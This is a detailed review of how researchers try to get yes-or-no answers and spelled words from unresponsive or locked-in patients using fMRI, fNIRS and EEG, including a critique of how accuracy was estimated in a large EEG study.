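Osborne and colleagues propose that the difficulty of choosing between two responses explains why some patients can follow commands but not answer questions. Disorders of consciousness often involve damage to the long-range networks that connect frontal and parietal regions, and earlier work had linked the extent of that damage to how complex a patient's behavior could be. A patient with moderate damage might therefore be able to follow a command but not make that choice. They present this as a hypothesis because nobody had compared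 brain damage in patients who could only follow commands with damage in patients who could also communicate.

The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment isolates only one part of answering, and in an unusual form. The volunteers chose freely, with no question to answer, fact to retrieve or code to apply. A person answering "Is your father's name Thomas?" has much less freedom, because the fact determines the answer and the code determines the image. The volunteers also had to make up a sequence of six movements and keep track of it, while a patient only has to repeat one image, so some of the extra frontal activity may come from composing sequences.

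Osborne and colleagues also found that the extra brain activity for choosing did not depend on whether the volunteers moved or only imagined moving. They infer that a patient who answers through imagery shows the same level of cognitive function as one who answers by gesture. They acknowledge that 13 volunteers may be too few to reveal a difference, though they found none even at very lenient statistical thresholds.

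Bardin's patient could answer with gestures but not through imagery, so a person who can gesture an answer may still be unable to give one in the scanner. This result need not conflict with the Ontario study. Nodding for "yes" is a lifelong habit, while answering with imagined swimming is a rule that the patient has only just learned. The Ontario volunteers never had to learn such a rule, so the experiment could not measure how much harder learning one makes the task.

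### Four failures that can look alike

When an answer goes wrong, researchers see a blank scan or an incorrect reply, and several different events could have produced either.

A patient may not have answered at all, as may have happened with the sixth question in the 2010 study, for which the scan showed no readable response. If every scan had to be classified as "yes" or "no", such a scan would be assigned an answer at random. A patient can also produce a strong signal without answering, by imagining tennis every time the cue sounds without considering the question.

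The patient may have understood the question and used the code properly but still given a wrong answer, either because he misremembered the fact or because he replied falsely on purpose.

The patient may have had the right answer in mind and the researchers misread it. This can happen because of noise, a delay like the one Bardin suspected, or the patient getting the code backwards and imagining tennis to mean "no".

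The patient may also have answered a different question from the one asked. Someone who hears "brother" as "mother" can reply truthfully and still appear to be wrong. With yes-or-no questions, the reply to the misheard question will often match the correct answer to the real one, so the mishearing goes unnoticed.

Researchers can run further scans to narrow this down:

| What happened | Ask the same question again | Reverse the code | Ask a simpler or reworded question |
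|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | A patient who was asleep may now reply; random replies disagree about half the time | The reply flips if the patient always imagines tennis | A reply may appear if the first question was too long |
| Wrong answer | Usually the same wrong reply | The same wrong reply | The same wrong reply in any wording, though easier facts come out right |
| Right answer, misread | An error from noise tends to disappear; a backwards code or a delay persists | The reply may change if the new explanation clears up the confusion | Even very easy questions come out wrong if the code is backwards |
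| Misunderstood question | Often the same reply | The same reply | The reply may change once the patient understands |

Repeating the question is most useful for detecting answers that arose by chance. It does little to distinguish other causes of a wrong answer, because a patient who misremembers a fact, mishears a word or mixes up the imagery for yes and no can give the same wrong answer twice. If the scan shows no response, it may be more useful to repeat the localizer, in which the patient is told to imagine playing tennis. If he promptly does so, he is awake, can hear the word and can still produce the signal. He may have found the question too difficult or not wanted to answer it, but this kind of scan can't show which.

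When the code is reversed, imagining tennis means "no" and imagining walking through the house means "yes". A patient with a real answer has to switch images to keep the decoded reply the same. If the patient always imagines tennis, the reply flips. It also flips if the patient understands the question but forgets that the code has changed. A second question with the opposite answer distinguishes these two cases, because only the patient who forgot the change will switch images between the questions. The drawback of this check is that a person with a damaged memory has to unlearn one arbitrary rule and learn another.

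Asking simpler questions is the best way to find out whether a patient has misunderstood a question or is using the codes for yes and no backwards. If a man answers wrongly about his own name, his sex and whether he has a sister, a reversed code would explain it, since he is unlikely to be mistaken about all three. If he answers these correctly but gets a long question wrong, the code works, and he has either misunderstood the question or misremembered the fact. Rewording the question can then help show which, because it should clear up a misunderstanding but not a false memory.

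All of these checks take time with a patient who tires easily. In *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness*, Gibson, Fernández-Espejo and colleagues (2014) tried to give 14 patients a full set of bedside, fMRI and EEG tests that covered only command following, and obtained complete data from six.

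## Answering by attention, and other codes inside the scanner

The tennis-and-house code requires the patient to remember an arbitrary rule and produce the same image repeatedly. Neither is essential to answering a question, because a scanner can detect other things people do deliberately. One of the simplest is listening for a word.

### Counting "yes"

A word produces more brain activity when a person is listening for it than when their attention is elsewhere. Naci, Cusack and colleagues (2013), in *The Brain's Silent Messenger*, used this effect to get answers from healthy volunteers at the University of Western Ontario. Each volunteer gave an answer by paying attention to that word, rather than by imagining a scene.

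One of the researchers' questions was "Do you have brothers or sisters?" The volunteer then heard a voice repeating "yes" in some stretches and "no" in others, with spoken digits mixed in as distractions. Someone who had a sister counted every "yes" and ignored every "no". The researchers then compared the two kinds of stretch in the brain regions that become more active when a person pays attention. More activity during the "yes" stretches meant the answer was "yes".

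The recording contains both "yes" and "no" whatever the answer is, so if one person's scan shows more activity for "yes" and another's for "no", the difference has to come from what each was listening for. As with the tennis and house imagery, a patient who sleeps through the scan should produce neither answer.

Answering by attention probably requires less memory because the patient listens for the word "yes" or "no" itself and doesn't have to learn that tennis stands for "yes". The word is also repeated every few seconds, which reminds a patient whose attention has drifted what to listen for; the neutral cue "answer" does not. The patient also doesn't have to imagine anything, which helps because some healthy people show no reliable activity when they try.

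The patient still has to understand the question, work out the answer and remember it until the recording ends. Counting also takes working memory, although losing count does little harm as long as the patient keeps listening for the right word. Hearing matters more here than in the imagery code, since the patient has to pick out a short word from similar sounds in a noisy scanner.

Naci and her colleagues correctly decoded 90% of the answers from their 15 volunteers, most of whom needed less than three minutes of scanning to convey an answer. They found that the attention method worked in more individuals than the imagery code and took less time. That is a good reason to try it with patients, but imagined tennis had worked better in healthy people than in patients, so the results don't show that patients will find the attention method easier.

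### Three patients, two of whom answered

Naci and Owen (2013), in *Making Every Word Count for Nonresponsive Patients*, tried the attention method with three patients with severe brain injuries, two diagnosed as minimally conscious and one as vegetative. The researchers first told the patients what to attend to, and their brain activity showed that all three followed the instruction. These scans served the same purpose as the localizers in the 2010 study, by showing what attention looked like in each patient before the researchers interpreted any answers.

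Two of the three patients, one with each diagnosis, then answered questions about simple facts that the researchers could check, such as the patient's name and whether he was in a hospital. Both gave correct answers repeatedly, which makes luck a less likely explanation, since noise alone would produce a single correct answer half the time. The third patient could direct attention when told to but did not communicate. Other researchers had found the same gap between following a command and answering when they used imagery.

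The minimally conscious patient who answered had not managed to communicate in any of several bedside examinations. The other patient had been in a vegetative state for 12 years before the scan and kept the diagnosis afterwards. The 2010 headline about a vegetative patient answering questions was wrong about Patient 23 but fits this patient much better.

Still, two patients are very few, and the study did not randomly sample people with these diagnoses, so it can't show what proportion of patients could answer this way.

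In 2015, Osborne and colleagues counted three patients who had answered, based on the 2010 study, the attention study and a third report, in which a patient answered by imagery. But the first two reports alone describe three such patients, so either the third report describes one of them again or Osborne and colleagues left someone out. If a patient appears twice, it is most likely the one who had been vegetative for 12 years. If so, that patient answered through two different codes. This would be stronger evidence than two sessions with one code, because a quirk of the imagery analysis would be unlikely to recur in an analysis of attention.

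Researchers have also tried the words "yes" and "no" with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the faint magnetic fields produced by nerve cells and, like EEG, tracks brain activity on a scale of milliseconds. Kurmanavičiūtė, Kataja and colleagues (2023), in *Target of selective auditory attention can be robustly followed with MEG*, had 15 healthy people listen to two speakers whose "yes" and "no" alternated. They aimed to identify the attended speaker without averaging many brain responses, which could make such a code much faster than fMRI. The researchers told participants which speaker to attend to, so the study tested command following and did not have anyone answer questions.

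### Four answers from two mental tasks

A yes-or-no code is slow if the patient wants to say something that the questioner hasn't thought of. The obvious way to offer more options is to add a mental task for each. Sorger, Dahmen and colleagues (2009), in *Another kind of ‘BOLD Response’*, describe an earlier experiment in which people steered through a simple maze on a screen this way. They imagined moving the right hand or the left, did mental arithmetic, or talked silently to themselves, and each task stood for one direction. Each step took two minutes and 15 seconds because the researchers averaged three attempts at each command.

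Sorger's group in Maastricht had also tried using the strength of the signal. Volunteers watched a display of their brain activity and learned to bring it to a low, middle or high level. Using four levels would be demanding for a patient, because distinguishing them took four training sessions, and even then the researchers had to average across all four.

In their 2009 study, Sorger and colleagues used the timing of mental tasks to encode answers. The blood response is slow, but its delay is fairly regular. If someone starts a task five seconds later, the signal rises about five seconds later, and if they continue the task for longer, the signal stays up for longer. One mental task can therefore stand for several answers, depending on when the person starts and stops.

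The volunteers chose among four answers, A to D. Each answer had its own combination of mental task, starting time and stopping time, and any two answers differed in at least two of these. Each of the two tasks was used for two answers, so answers that shared a task differed in both starting and stopping time.

A display cued the volunteers, so they did not have to memorize the combinations. They first saw a question such as "Which fruit do you like most?" with its four answers, and then a moving bar highlighted the answers' letters at different times. A volunteer who wanted to answer A watched that letter, began imagining a movement when it lit up and stopped ten seconds later when it went dark. Each answer took one minute, including the rest periods before and after.

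As in the 2010 study, the researchers started with a localizer scan, which lasted about 14 minutes. Each volunteer performed three tasks (imagined movement, mental arithmetic and inner speech) nine times each. The researchers then picked the two tasks that gave that person's clearest signals and a small brain region for each task. Seven of the eight volunteers used imagined movement and inner speech, and the other used imagined movement and arithmetic. The best regions varied considerably even among these healthy volunteers.

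To read an answer, a computer compared the signal from the two regions with the curve expected for each of the four answers. It measured each match with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no relationship, and chose the answer with the highest value. An experimenter then told the volunteer the result over the intercom, while the volunteer was still in the scanner.

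The computer got 37 of 39 answers right (94.9%), against the 25% expected from guessing, and made no mistakes with six of the eight volunteers. The experimenters did not know the answers in advance. They checked the computer's results against a questionnaire that the volunteers filled in afterwards, which isn't possible with a patient who cannot communicate.

In one of the two mistakes, the volunteer had moved, and a better correction for head movement later recovered the right answer. In the other, none of the four curves matched the signal (the best correlation was 0.06), and Sorger and colleagues suspect that the volunteer performed the task incorrectly. The computer always had to choose an answer, so it reported the best of four bad matches. This is the problem described earlier, in which a program counts a blank scan as "no".

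The published correlations suggest that rejecting weak matches could reduce errors. Of the 39 answers, the two that were misread had the lowest correlations with their best-matching curves, at 0.06 and 0.18. The next lowest, at 0.20, was correct. Rejecting any match below 0.19 would have caught both mistakes without losing a correct answer. But such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, and two mistakes are too few to be confident that it would work on the next volunteer. A strong match can also be ambiguous. In one correct trial, the curve for B had a correlation of 0.82 and the curve for A had 0.81, so a little more noise could have changed the answer.

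### Spelling a film title

In 2012, Sorger and her colleagues extended the method so that healthy volunteers could spell out answers in their own words. Three mental tasks, three starting times and three durations give 27 combinations, enough for 26 letters and a space.

According to Scientific American, each of three rows of letters on the screen had its own task: imagining a movement (such as tracing flowers), doing mental arithmetic, or silently reciting a poem or prayer. When the chosen letter lit up, the volunteer performed that row's task until the highlighting ended. The computer identified 82% of the letters correctly, compared with about 4% expected from guessing.

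Each letter took 50 seconds on average. Scientific American's *New Brain-Machine Spelling Device Could Help the Paralyzed Communicate* gives the example of a volunteer who had last watched *Top Gun*, for which the computer produced "TOPFUN". At the average speed, spelling the film's title with its space takes just under six minutes, not much longer than one yes-or-no answer took in the 2010 study.

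Most people who know the film could correct that error, because it is easy to spot and words contain more letters than a reader needs. A misread "yes" can't be detected this way, since "no" would have been an equally plausible answer. An 82% success rate is therefore more useful for letters than it would be for yes-or-no answers, although names and numbers are harder to correct than film titles.

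The 27 squares could hold pictures of food and drink instead of letters, or common words that a patient could combine into simple sentences. The Maastricht researchers have since tried to read the shape of a letter that a person imagines, which would remove the need for timing. So far they have only distinguished an H from a T, with 80% accuracy, in a few healthy people.

### Why timing may be harder for patients

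Sorger and colleagues designed their method mainly for people with locked-in syndrome, and suggest using it in the weeks after a stroke, before the patient has another way to communicate. That seems a sensible place to start, because these patients are conscious and many could understand the display.

Many patients with disorders of consciousness cannot keep their eyes on a letter on a screen, let alone follow a moving bar. Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues (2012) rejected visual material for this reason in *Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI*. A spoken version of the Maastricht method might be possible, but the patient would have to keep track of the options by ear.

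Timing may be a more serious problem. In the tennis-and-house code, a response that starts five seconds late still overlaps with most of its half-minute period, and the location of the activity still identifies the image. In the Maastricht code, a five-second difference can help distinguish one answer from another. A delay like the one Bardin suspected in the woman with a stroke would distort any code that relies on starting times.

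Sorger and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty and suggest measuring the shape of each patient's own blood response instead of assuming a standard one. That would help if the delay is always the same, but not if a tired patient starts promptly on one question and late on the next. They also say a localizer from one session can serve for later sessions, which would save a patient 14 minutes each time. But the New York group had a patient whose patterns changed between sessions, so a team would have to check this first.

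### Picturing the answer itself

Hampshire and colleagues tested whether an unresponsive patient could reason, using a code that needs neither an arbitrary rule nor precise timing. In each trial, the participant heard a statement about the order of two objects, such as "the face is not followed by the house", worked out which was in front (here, the house) and pictured it. Imagining a face and imagining a house activate different brain regions, so the researchers could look for the answer directly.

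The researchers first tested 20 healthy volunteers, 15 of whom showed clear activity when simply told to imagine a house. When those 15 had ten seconds to solve each problem and picture the answer, the scans showed the correct pattern in 80% of them. With five seconds, the figure fell to 47%, even though the faster version included more problems. The researchers therefore used the slower version with their patient.

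The patient, a 45-year-old man, had extensive brain damage, especially in the frontal and temporal lobes, after a car hit him in 2008. He met the criteria for the vegetative state on nine of 11 days of bedside testing, and on the other two he made movements that might have been signs of awareness. Earlier fMRI and EEG tests had produced no evidence that he understood speech. But on the day of the reasoning test he followed instructions to imagine things, and Hampshire and colleagues conclude that he also solved the reasoning problems.

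Every statement named both objects, so the word "house" alone can't explain why he pictured a house after some statements and a face after others. It is also impressive that a man with so much frontal damage could follow a sentence that many healthy people would have to think about twice.

This tested the patient's reasoning but did not yet give him a way to communicate. The researchers grouped the problems by their correct answers and looked for a difference between the groups. That can show that a patient tends to get problems right, but it requires knowing the answers beforehand. To learn something new from him, they would have had to read each answer separately. The code would also be awkward for most yes-or-no questions, because few have answers as easy to picture as a house.

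### Which code suits which patient

The codes make quite different demands, and researchers have tried only some of them with patients:

| Code | What the patient has to do | Results with patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis or house | Remember which image means "yes" and keep it up for half a minute at a time | Correct answers from Patient 23, and from a patient in a later report |
| Counting "yes" or "no" | Hear the words clearly and listen for one of them | Correct answers from two of three patients |
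| Imagined swimming at the right option | Hold back during the wrong options and start promptly at the right one | No answers that the researchers could interpret with confidence |
| Four answers, by task and timing | Watch a display, switch between two tasks, and start and stop on cue | None in the 2009 study; healthy volunteers only |
| Spelling, by task and timing | The same with three tasks, and spell | None in the 2012 study; healthy volunteers only |
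| Picturing a face or a house | Solve a problem and picture the answer | One patient solved problems whose answers the researchers knew |

The two codes that have produced correct yes-or-no answers from patients also depend the least on precise timing. They may have succeeded partly because researchers have tried them more often, but their success also fits what is known about the patients. Someone who is slow, tires easily and loses track of instructions will probably do better with two possible answers and plenty of time than with 27 and a five-second deadline.

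The best code for a particular patient may depend more on the type of injury than on the code's average accuracy. Counting words is a poor choice for someone who hears badly, and the Maastricht display requires sight. A person with locked-in syndrome who can read but has lost much of their hearing might do best with the speller, although the study that introduced it included no patients.

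## Moving the channel to the bedside: light, scalp electrodes and training

Both codes that have produced correct yes-or-no answers from patients need an fMRI scanner, which makes them impractical for everyday conversation. A patient in pain at night would have to wait for an appointment, and one whose alertness comes and goes might sleep through it. A patient in intensive care also needs a nurse and a respiratory technologist present throughout the session, which can take an hour.

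Some patients can't be scanned safely. In *Improving Diagnosis and Prognosis in Acute Severe Brain Injury*, Kazazian, Norton and colleagues (2021) set out a seven-year study of 350 unresponsive patients in London, Ontario, and rule out scanning for those with raised pressure inside the skull, an unstable heart or unstable breathing. Bedside methods also exclude some patients, because drains and surgical openings in the skull get in the way of electrodes and light sensors, and a large bleed can block the light. A hospital would probably need more than one method to reach most of its patients.

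### Timing the light

fNIRS measures much the same blood changes as fMRI, so in principle a patient can answer with the same imagery. The main difficulty is the scalp. The light crosses it on the way in and again on the way out, and the scalp has its own blood supply, so a flush of blood in the skin can pass for brain activity.

Researchers can address this in two ways. One is to place a few detectors only 8 mm from a light source, where the returning light has mostly traveled through the scalp, and then remove that scalp signal from the recordings of the more distant detectors. The other, time-resolved fNIRS, sends in extremely short pulses of light and measures when the light returns. Light that has reached the brain has traveled farther, so it arrives later than light that has passed only through the scalp.

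Abdalmalak, Milej and colleagues (2017) used the second method in *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy*. In their earlier work with healthy volunteers, measuring the light's average travel time detected imagined movement with a sensitivity of 93% relative to fMRI. Measuring the amount of returning light, which is roughly what ordinary fNIRS does, had a sensitivity of 64%.

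### Three questions in intensive care

Their patient was a 75-year-old man on a ventilator in intensive care. He had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease that attacks the nerves outside the brain and can cause almost total paralysis. He could move his eyes only a few millimeters, and in the days before the study he had not done so consistently. Before the paralysis became complete, he had asked his doctors not to sedate him, so sedatives were not affecting his mind during the study.

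They placed four detectors over the regions that plan movement, including the supplementary motor area. As in the fMRI studies, they first told him to imagine tennis to check that he could produce the signal. Then they asked whether a name was his last name, whether he was in pain and whether he felt safe. They told him to imagine tennis for "yes" and relax for "no". They asked each question five times, with 30 seconds to respond and 30 seconds of rest, so an answer took five and a half minutes.

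Right afterwards, someone held his eyelids open and he answered the same questions with his eyes, moving them up and down for "yes" and side to side for "no". All three answers matched his earlier ones. The name was his, he was not in pain, and he felt safe.

The eye movements make this case valuable because only he could have told the researchers whether he was in pain. Three matches are not many, since coin tosses would produce them one time in eight. The signals are more persuasive. The change in blood oxygen, measured against its normal variation at rest, was 5.9 for the first "yes" and 12.7 for the second, but only 1.1 for the "no".

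Because "no" meant rest, his "no" could also have meant he was asleep. But he answered "yes" to the next question, so he was probably awake, and he gave the same answer with his eyes. That check isn't possible with a patient who can't move their eyes. Abdalmalak and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a second mental task for "no". They had also wanted to ask about a false name, to get a "no" they could check against his records, but they left it out to save time and avoid tiring him.

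The decision rule also favored "yes", because one active detector out of four was enough and noise in any of them could produce a false "yes". The program that judged each detector was trained on simulated signals. It was right on 80% of 20 recordings from healthy people, but 15 of those recordings were of imagery, so a program that always reported "active" would have scored 75%. The strong signals and the match with his eyes are better reasons to believe this man's answers than the program's accuracy.

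The heart and lungs can also change blood oxygen. His heart rate stayed steady during the answers, and the ventilator kept his breathing constant, so neither is a likely explanation.

### What changes when the brain is injured

Guillain-Barré syndrome largely spares the brain, although about a third of patients have some mental disturbance. The case therefore tested the equipment with someone who could almost certainly understand the questions. It did not show whether patients with disorders of consciousness could do the same. When Abdalmalak and colleagues published, they knew of only one fNIRS study that had tried imagined movement with such patients, and its effects appeared only when the researchers combined patients' results, which doesn't help in reading one person's answer.

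An injury also makes the recording harder. The brain may have reorganized so that the movement-planning regions no longer lie under the detectors, and pooled blood absorbs the light. Abdalmalak and colleagues recommend checking the patient's CT or MRI scans before placing the detectors, so the bedside method may still require a trip to a scanner.

Under the protocol from Kazazian and colleagues, if a patient's brain activity shows that they can follow commands, the team brings fNIRS to the bedside within 24 hours to ask yes-or-no questions. The patient again imagines playing tennis for "yes", but imagines walking through the house for "no", which fixes the weakness in the 2017 code. The first questions have obvious answers, such as "Are you in a supermarket?". The team also asks about pain and safety, but analyzes those replies only if the patient answers the obvious questions correctly.

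This order is sensible, but the light can't reach the parahippocampal gyrus, so for the second task fNIRS would have to rely on regions nearer the surface that also respond to imagined walking. Abdalmalak and colleagues wanted this validated in healthy people first. The study's ethics board has also barred the team from giving its results to the patients' doctors, because the board regards the work as research rather than care.

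Other groups have used fNIRS in people with ALS, training a decoder on each patient over many sessions, but their claims have had a troubled history.

### Rhythms that fade when a person moves

EEG has a large practical advantage over fNIRS because intensive care units already use it every day. The most common way to get a deliberate signal from EEG relies on the brain's movement areas. When a person is still, the activity of large groups of nerve cells there rises and falls in sync, about 8 to 12 times a second (the mu rhythm) and also around 18 to 26 times a second (part of the beta range). When the person moves a body part, or vividly imagines how moving it would feel, these rhythms weaken over the brain area that controls it.

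The hand areas lie toward the sides of the head and the foot area near the midline at the top. Each hand is controlled mainly by the opposite half of the brain. A computer can therefore use the location where the rhythm fades to distinguish imagining squeezing the right hand from imagining wriggling the toes.

Much of the work with these rhythms involves giving patients commands but not asking them questions. In *Effects of motor imagery brain-computer interface task on quantitative EEG features*, for example, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 43 patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness during five minutes of an imagined-movement task and compared it with a resting recording.

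### Listening for a rare sound

The other widely used signal is the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a rare event that the person is watching or listening for. If someone counts the occasional high beeps in a run of low ones, each high beep produces a P300. The response is much weaker if the person ignores the beeps. The P300 suits the attention codes described in the previous section because researchers can play two streams of sound, let the patient attend to one, and see which stream produces the stronger response.

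*Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, a case series about late-stage ALS, describes a similar EEG system. A synthetic male voice speaks "yes" and "no" in two interleaved streams, and listeners attend to the stream on one side. Three of the 20 short words last slightly longer, to give the listener something to detect. The computer compares the responses to all the attended words with those to all the unattended ones. Because the words start about half a second apart, an answer takes well under a minute.

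Seventeen of the 18 healthy people who tried the system did better than chance. Of seven patients with severe paralysis, two with advanced ALS controlled it perfectly, two others did no better than guessing, and none of the three who were locked in after a brainstem injury could control it. People with locked-in syndrome are aware, so these three failures must have occurred at some step between hearing the words and analyzing the recording.

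Other systems put the choices on a screen. The review *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* mentions an EEG study in which patients answered by focusing on a displayed "yes" or "no". Another review, *Recent applications of EEG-based brain-computer-interface in the medical field*, describes an audiovisual system that combines the P300 with flicker. When a person looks at a flickering option, the visual areas of the brain produce activity at the same rate, so options that flicker at different rates can reveal which one the person is looking at. One vegetative patient, one minimally conscious patient and one locked-in patient completed the tasks. This shows that a vegetative diagnosis doesn't rule out success, but without the number of patients who failed, we can't tell how often the method works.

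The same review includes a more striking case from Beijing Tiantan Hospital, where doctors assessed a woman who had been in a coma for four months after an operation for a brain hemorrhage. They used a flicker system that lets patients type or select answers by looking at them. "Coma" must be a loose description, since she had to look at a screen. The account doesn't include the questions or a score, so it is hard to know what she communicated. Like the Maastricht display, flicker and on-screen words require a steady gaze.

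### Forty-two patients, 48 questions at a time

*Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois, Korik and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt to get answers by EEG. It builds on a 2011 study in which three vegetative patients changed their movement-related EEG rhythms on command, and on later work that trained minimally conscious patients with sound as feedback. The team recruited 14 vegetative, 17 minimally conscious and 11 locked-in patients, one of them completely locked-in, and used two healthy men as a benchmark. They took a wireless 16-electrode headset to hospitals, care homes and private houses in the UK and Ireland.

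Each patient used one pair of imagined movements throughout, such as lifting a weight with the left arm or the right. Family or clinicians helped choose the pair, and the team avoided movements that depended on an injured part of the brain.

The first phase tested whether patients could follow commands. A recording told them which movement to imagine at each of the next 15 beeps, then switched to the other movement. In the second phase, patients practiced with feedback. They heard the command "left" or "right", and while they imagined the movement, a noise or a piece of music shifted toward one ear or the other, depending on how the computer interpreted their brain activity.

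The third phase added questions. One run contained 48 of them and took 8 to 11 minutes, much faster than one question per five-minute scan. The patient heard each question in the recorded voice of a relative or caregiver, then had five seconds to imagine moving one arm for "yes" or the other for "no".

du Bois and colleagues wrote the questions in pairs, so that each had a counterpart with the opposite answer. Some were about the patient's life ("Is your father's name …?", once with the right name and once with a wrong one) and some about the situation ("Are you facing the floor?"). Others tested simple logic ("Do apples grow on lamp posts?") or numbers and letters ("Is Y after B in the alphabet?"). The recorded instructions told patients not to worry about a question they couldn't answer and to relax until the next one.

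The patients who were asked questions had already passed two earlier phases. In the first phase, 31 of the 42 patients (74%) met the team's standard, and 28 of those went on to the third phase.

| Group | Recruited | Reached the questions | Question runs significantly above baseline | Accuracy while answering, by type of question | Accuracy in the baseline second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative | 14 | 6 | 26 of 57 | 76–78% | 61–65% |
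| Minimally conscious | 17 | 12 | 51 of 112 | 77–78% | 61–62% |
| Locked-in | 11 | 10 | 88 of 124 | 84–86% | 54–62% |
| Healthy | 2 | 2 | 4 of 4 | 84–89% | 61–66% |

The computer correctly classified 76 to 78% of the answers from vegetative and minimally conscious patients. Its errors were spread almost evenly between "yes" and "no", so it did not reach this accuracy by favoring one answer. The baseline figures come from the second before the answering period began. The article gives the baseline range as 54 to 65.5%, but the 54% comes from the locked-in group. For vegetative and minimally conscious patients alone, the baseline was about 61 to 65%, so accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points, depending on the type of question.

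It is odd that the baseline is above 50%. With only two possible replies, a computer guessing from brain activity recorded before the answer should do no better than chance.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the search

Part of the explanation is how the researchers calculated accuracy. To make the analysis as sensitive as possible for each person, they used a computer to search for the settings that worked best. For every run, it tried two sets of electrodes, three frequency ranges, two lengths of time window and between four and ten features of the signal, which makes 84 combinations if it tried every number of features in that range. For each combination, it recalculated the accuracy every 40 milliseconds, from shortly after the cue until seven seconds later. The team then reported the highest accuracy across all these settings and moments.

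The researchers did use cross-validation, a standard precaution. They trained a decoder to tell "yes" from "no" on five-sixths of the run and tested it on the remaining sixth, then repeated this until they had tested every part, so no decoder was tested on an answer it had been trained on. But they used those same test results to choose the settings and the moment, and cross-validation doesn't protect against that.

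As a rough calculation, a computer guessing at 48 answers gets 24 right on average, and a single attempt is typically three or four above or below that. The best of several thousand overlapping attempts could easily be eight or nine above the average, or 67 to 69% correct. Du Bois and colleagues averaged the peak accuracy over all question runs, including those that did not beat the baseline, and got about 70% for both the vegetative and minimally conscious groups.

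The baseline comparison is supposed to deal with this, because the team looked for a peak there too. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the baseline lasted one second and the answering period more than six, leaving far more moments in which to find a peak. The team also chose the settings based on their performance in the answering period. Both differences would raise the answering figure above the baseline even if the patient was not answering. In the question runs, the baseline second was also the last second of the spoken question, when a quick patient might already have begun to reply, which would have the opposite effect.

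The researchers also shuffled the trial labels 100 times and recalculated the accuracy, which is a good way to find out what the procedure produces from noise. But they compared the real and shuffled results moment by moment, which doesn't correct for having picked the best moment. Of 137 runs checked, 100 were significant by this test and only 74 by the comparison with baseline that the team used for its main results, so they did not choose the most generous test available.

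The similarity of the patients' scores is another reason for caution. Across all types of run, the vegetative patients' average accuracies clustered around 68%, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, and the minimally conscious patients' averages were similar, with a standard deviation of about one. The locked-in patients averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of nine. If some vegetative patients could use the system well and others not at all, one would expect their averages to differ more. One would expect averages this close if most of the accuracy came from the search and only a little from the patients.

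The locked-in group went through the same analysis and did clearly better, so the method detects a real signal in people known to be aware. Some of the vegetative and minimally conscious patients may still have been answering on some runs, perhaps when they were more alert. But the group averages are weak evidence of this and can't identify which patients they were.

The results for individual questions don't help much either. For one patient in each group, du Bois and colleagues list the questions with the best and worst results. The vegetative patient did well on "Do you live in Barcelona?" (90%) and on whether Y comes after B (85%), but badly on "Is water wet?" (64%). Noise is a simpler explanation for these differences than a strange pattern of abilities. The team had asked this patient each question only 27 to 29 times, and with that few attempts, a question with a true success rate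 of 77% would often score anywhere between about 61% and 93%. One of the healthy men scored only 53% on "Do we live on earth?", which he had heard three times.

### Reading one answer whose content nobody knows

In these runs, the decoder was trained on the other answers in the same run, each labeled with the response the patient should have given. A nurse asking a single new question has no such labeled answers. The team would have to train the decoder on one run and use it on a later one, after the electrodes have shifted a little and the patient has become more tired or more awake. du Bois and colleagues warn that accuracy may not carry over between runs in these patients. A decoder trained on questions may also learn to detect something other than the imagined movement.

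They acknowledge this limit. They describe the third phase mainly as a way to study cognition, and call the use of their system for communication theoretical until someone tests whether patients can give reliable single answers. They suggest that averaging over repetitions of a question might allow slow communication. This would lose much of the speed that makes EEG attractive.

The claim that 74% of patients passed the first phase should also be read with caution. More than half of the vegetative patients (8 of 14) passed, whereas in the pooled study by Bodien's group only about one in five patients in a coma or vegetative state followed a command on fMRI or EEG. Patients here had more than one session, which gives those whose condition fluctuates more chances to pass. But the first phase presented the two movements in long blocks. EEG drifts over time, and a decoder can register that drift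 as a difference between the movements. The team left the first phase out of one comparison for this reason, but still used it to decide which patients went forward.

Patients who failed the first phase never heard the questions. The team lists this as a limitation, since some of these patients might have responded better to a relative's voice than to a series of beeps.

### A familiar voice, and practice

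Du Bois's group found some support for that idea. When they counted only the runs that beat the baseline, the vegetative patients did better on the questions than in training or feedback, and slightly better than the minimally conscious patients. The researchers suggest that a relative's voice engaged the vegetative patients.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, although the idea is appealing and using a familiar voice takes almost no effort. The comparison with the minimally conscious group involved five vegetative patients and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). When the team included all the runs, the two groups were within a percentage point of each other. The question runs also differed from the others in content and variety as well as voice, and no patient heard the same questions from a stranger.

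There is no clear evidence that practice helped. Some patients improved over the sessions, particularly those who were locked-in, but accuracy with feedback was no better than in training without it. The team may have unintentionally made learning harder by recalibrating the decoder at each session. Patients need the system to respond consistently while they learn to use it, but the brain activity that moved the music correctly one week might not do so the next.

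### A tone that speeds up and slows down

Feedback is also central to the beeping-tone study mentioned at the start, which Claassen's group at Columbia University published in *Brain* in October 2026. Its 41 patients had acute brain injuries and had been in the hospital for only a few days, whereas most earlier studies of yes-or-no answering involved patients months or years after injury.

According to Arab48's *بدون جراحة* (2026), a news report on the study, the patients wore headphones and heard a recorded voice ask them to speed up the beeps by repeatedly trying to open and close the right hand. To slow the beeps, they were to stop trying. A computer beside the bed analyzed the EEG as it came in and adjusted the tone. The voice encouraged patients when they came close to the target and congratulated them when they reached it.

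After a short training period, 13 of the 41 patients (32%) could control the tone, including all eight whom a separate EEG test had identified as having cognitive motor dissociation. It is encouraging that these eight followed commands on two different tests. For the other five, the feedback may have helped them show an ability that the separate test had missed, or some of them may have hit the target by luck.

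Four of the 13 patients who could control the tone regained consciousness before they left the hospital, compared with one of the 28 who could not. This fits the group's earlier finding that patients with cognitive motor dissociation tend to recover better. Five recoveries are too few to base a prognosis on whether a patient can control the tone.

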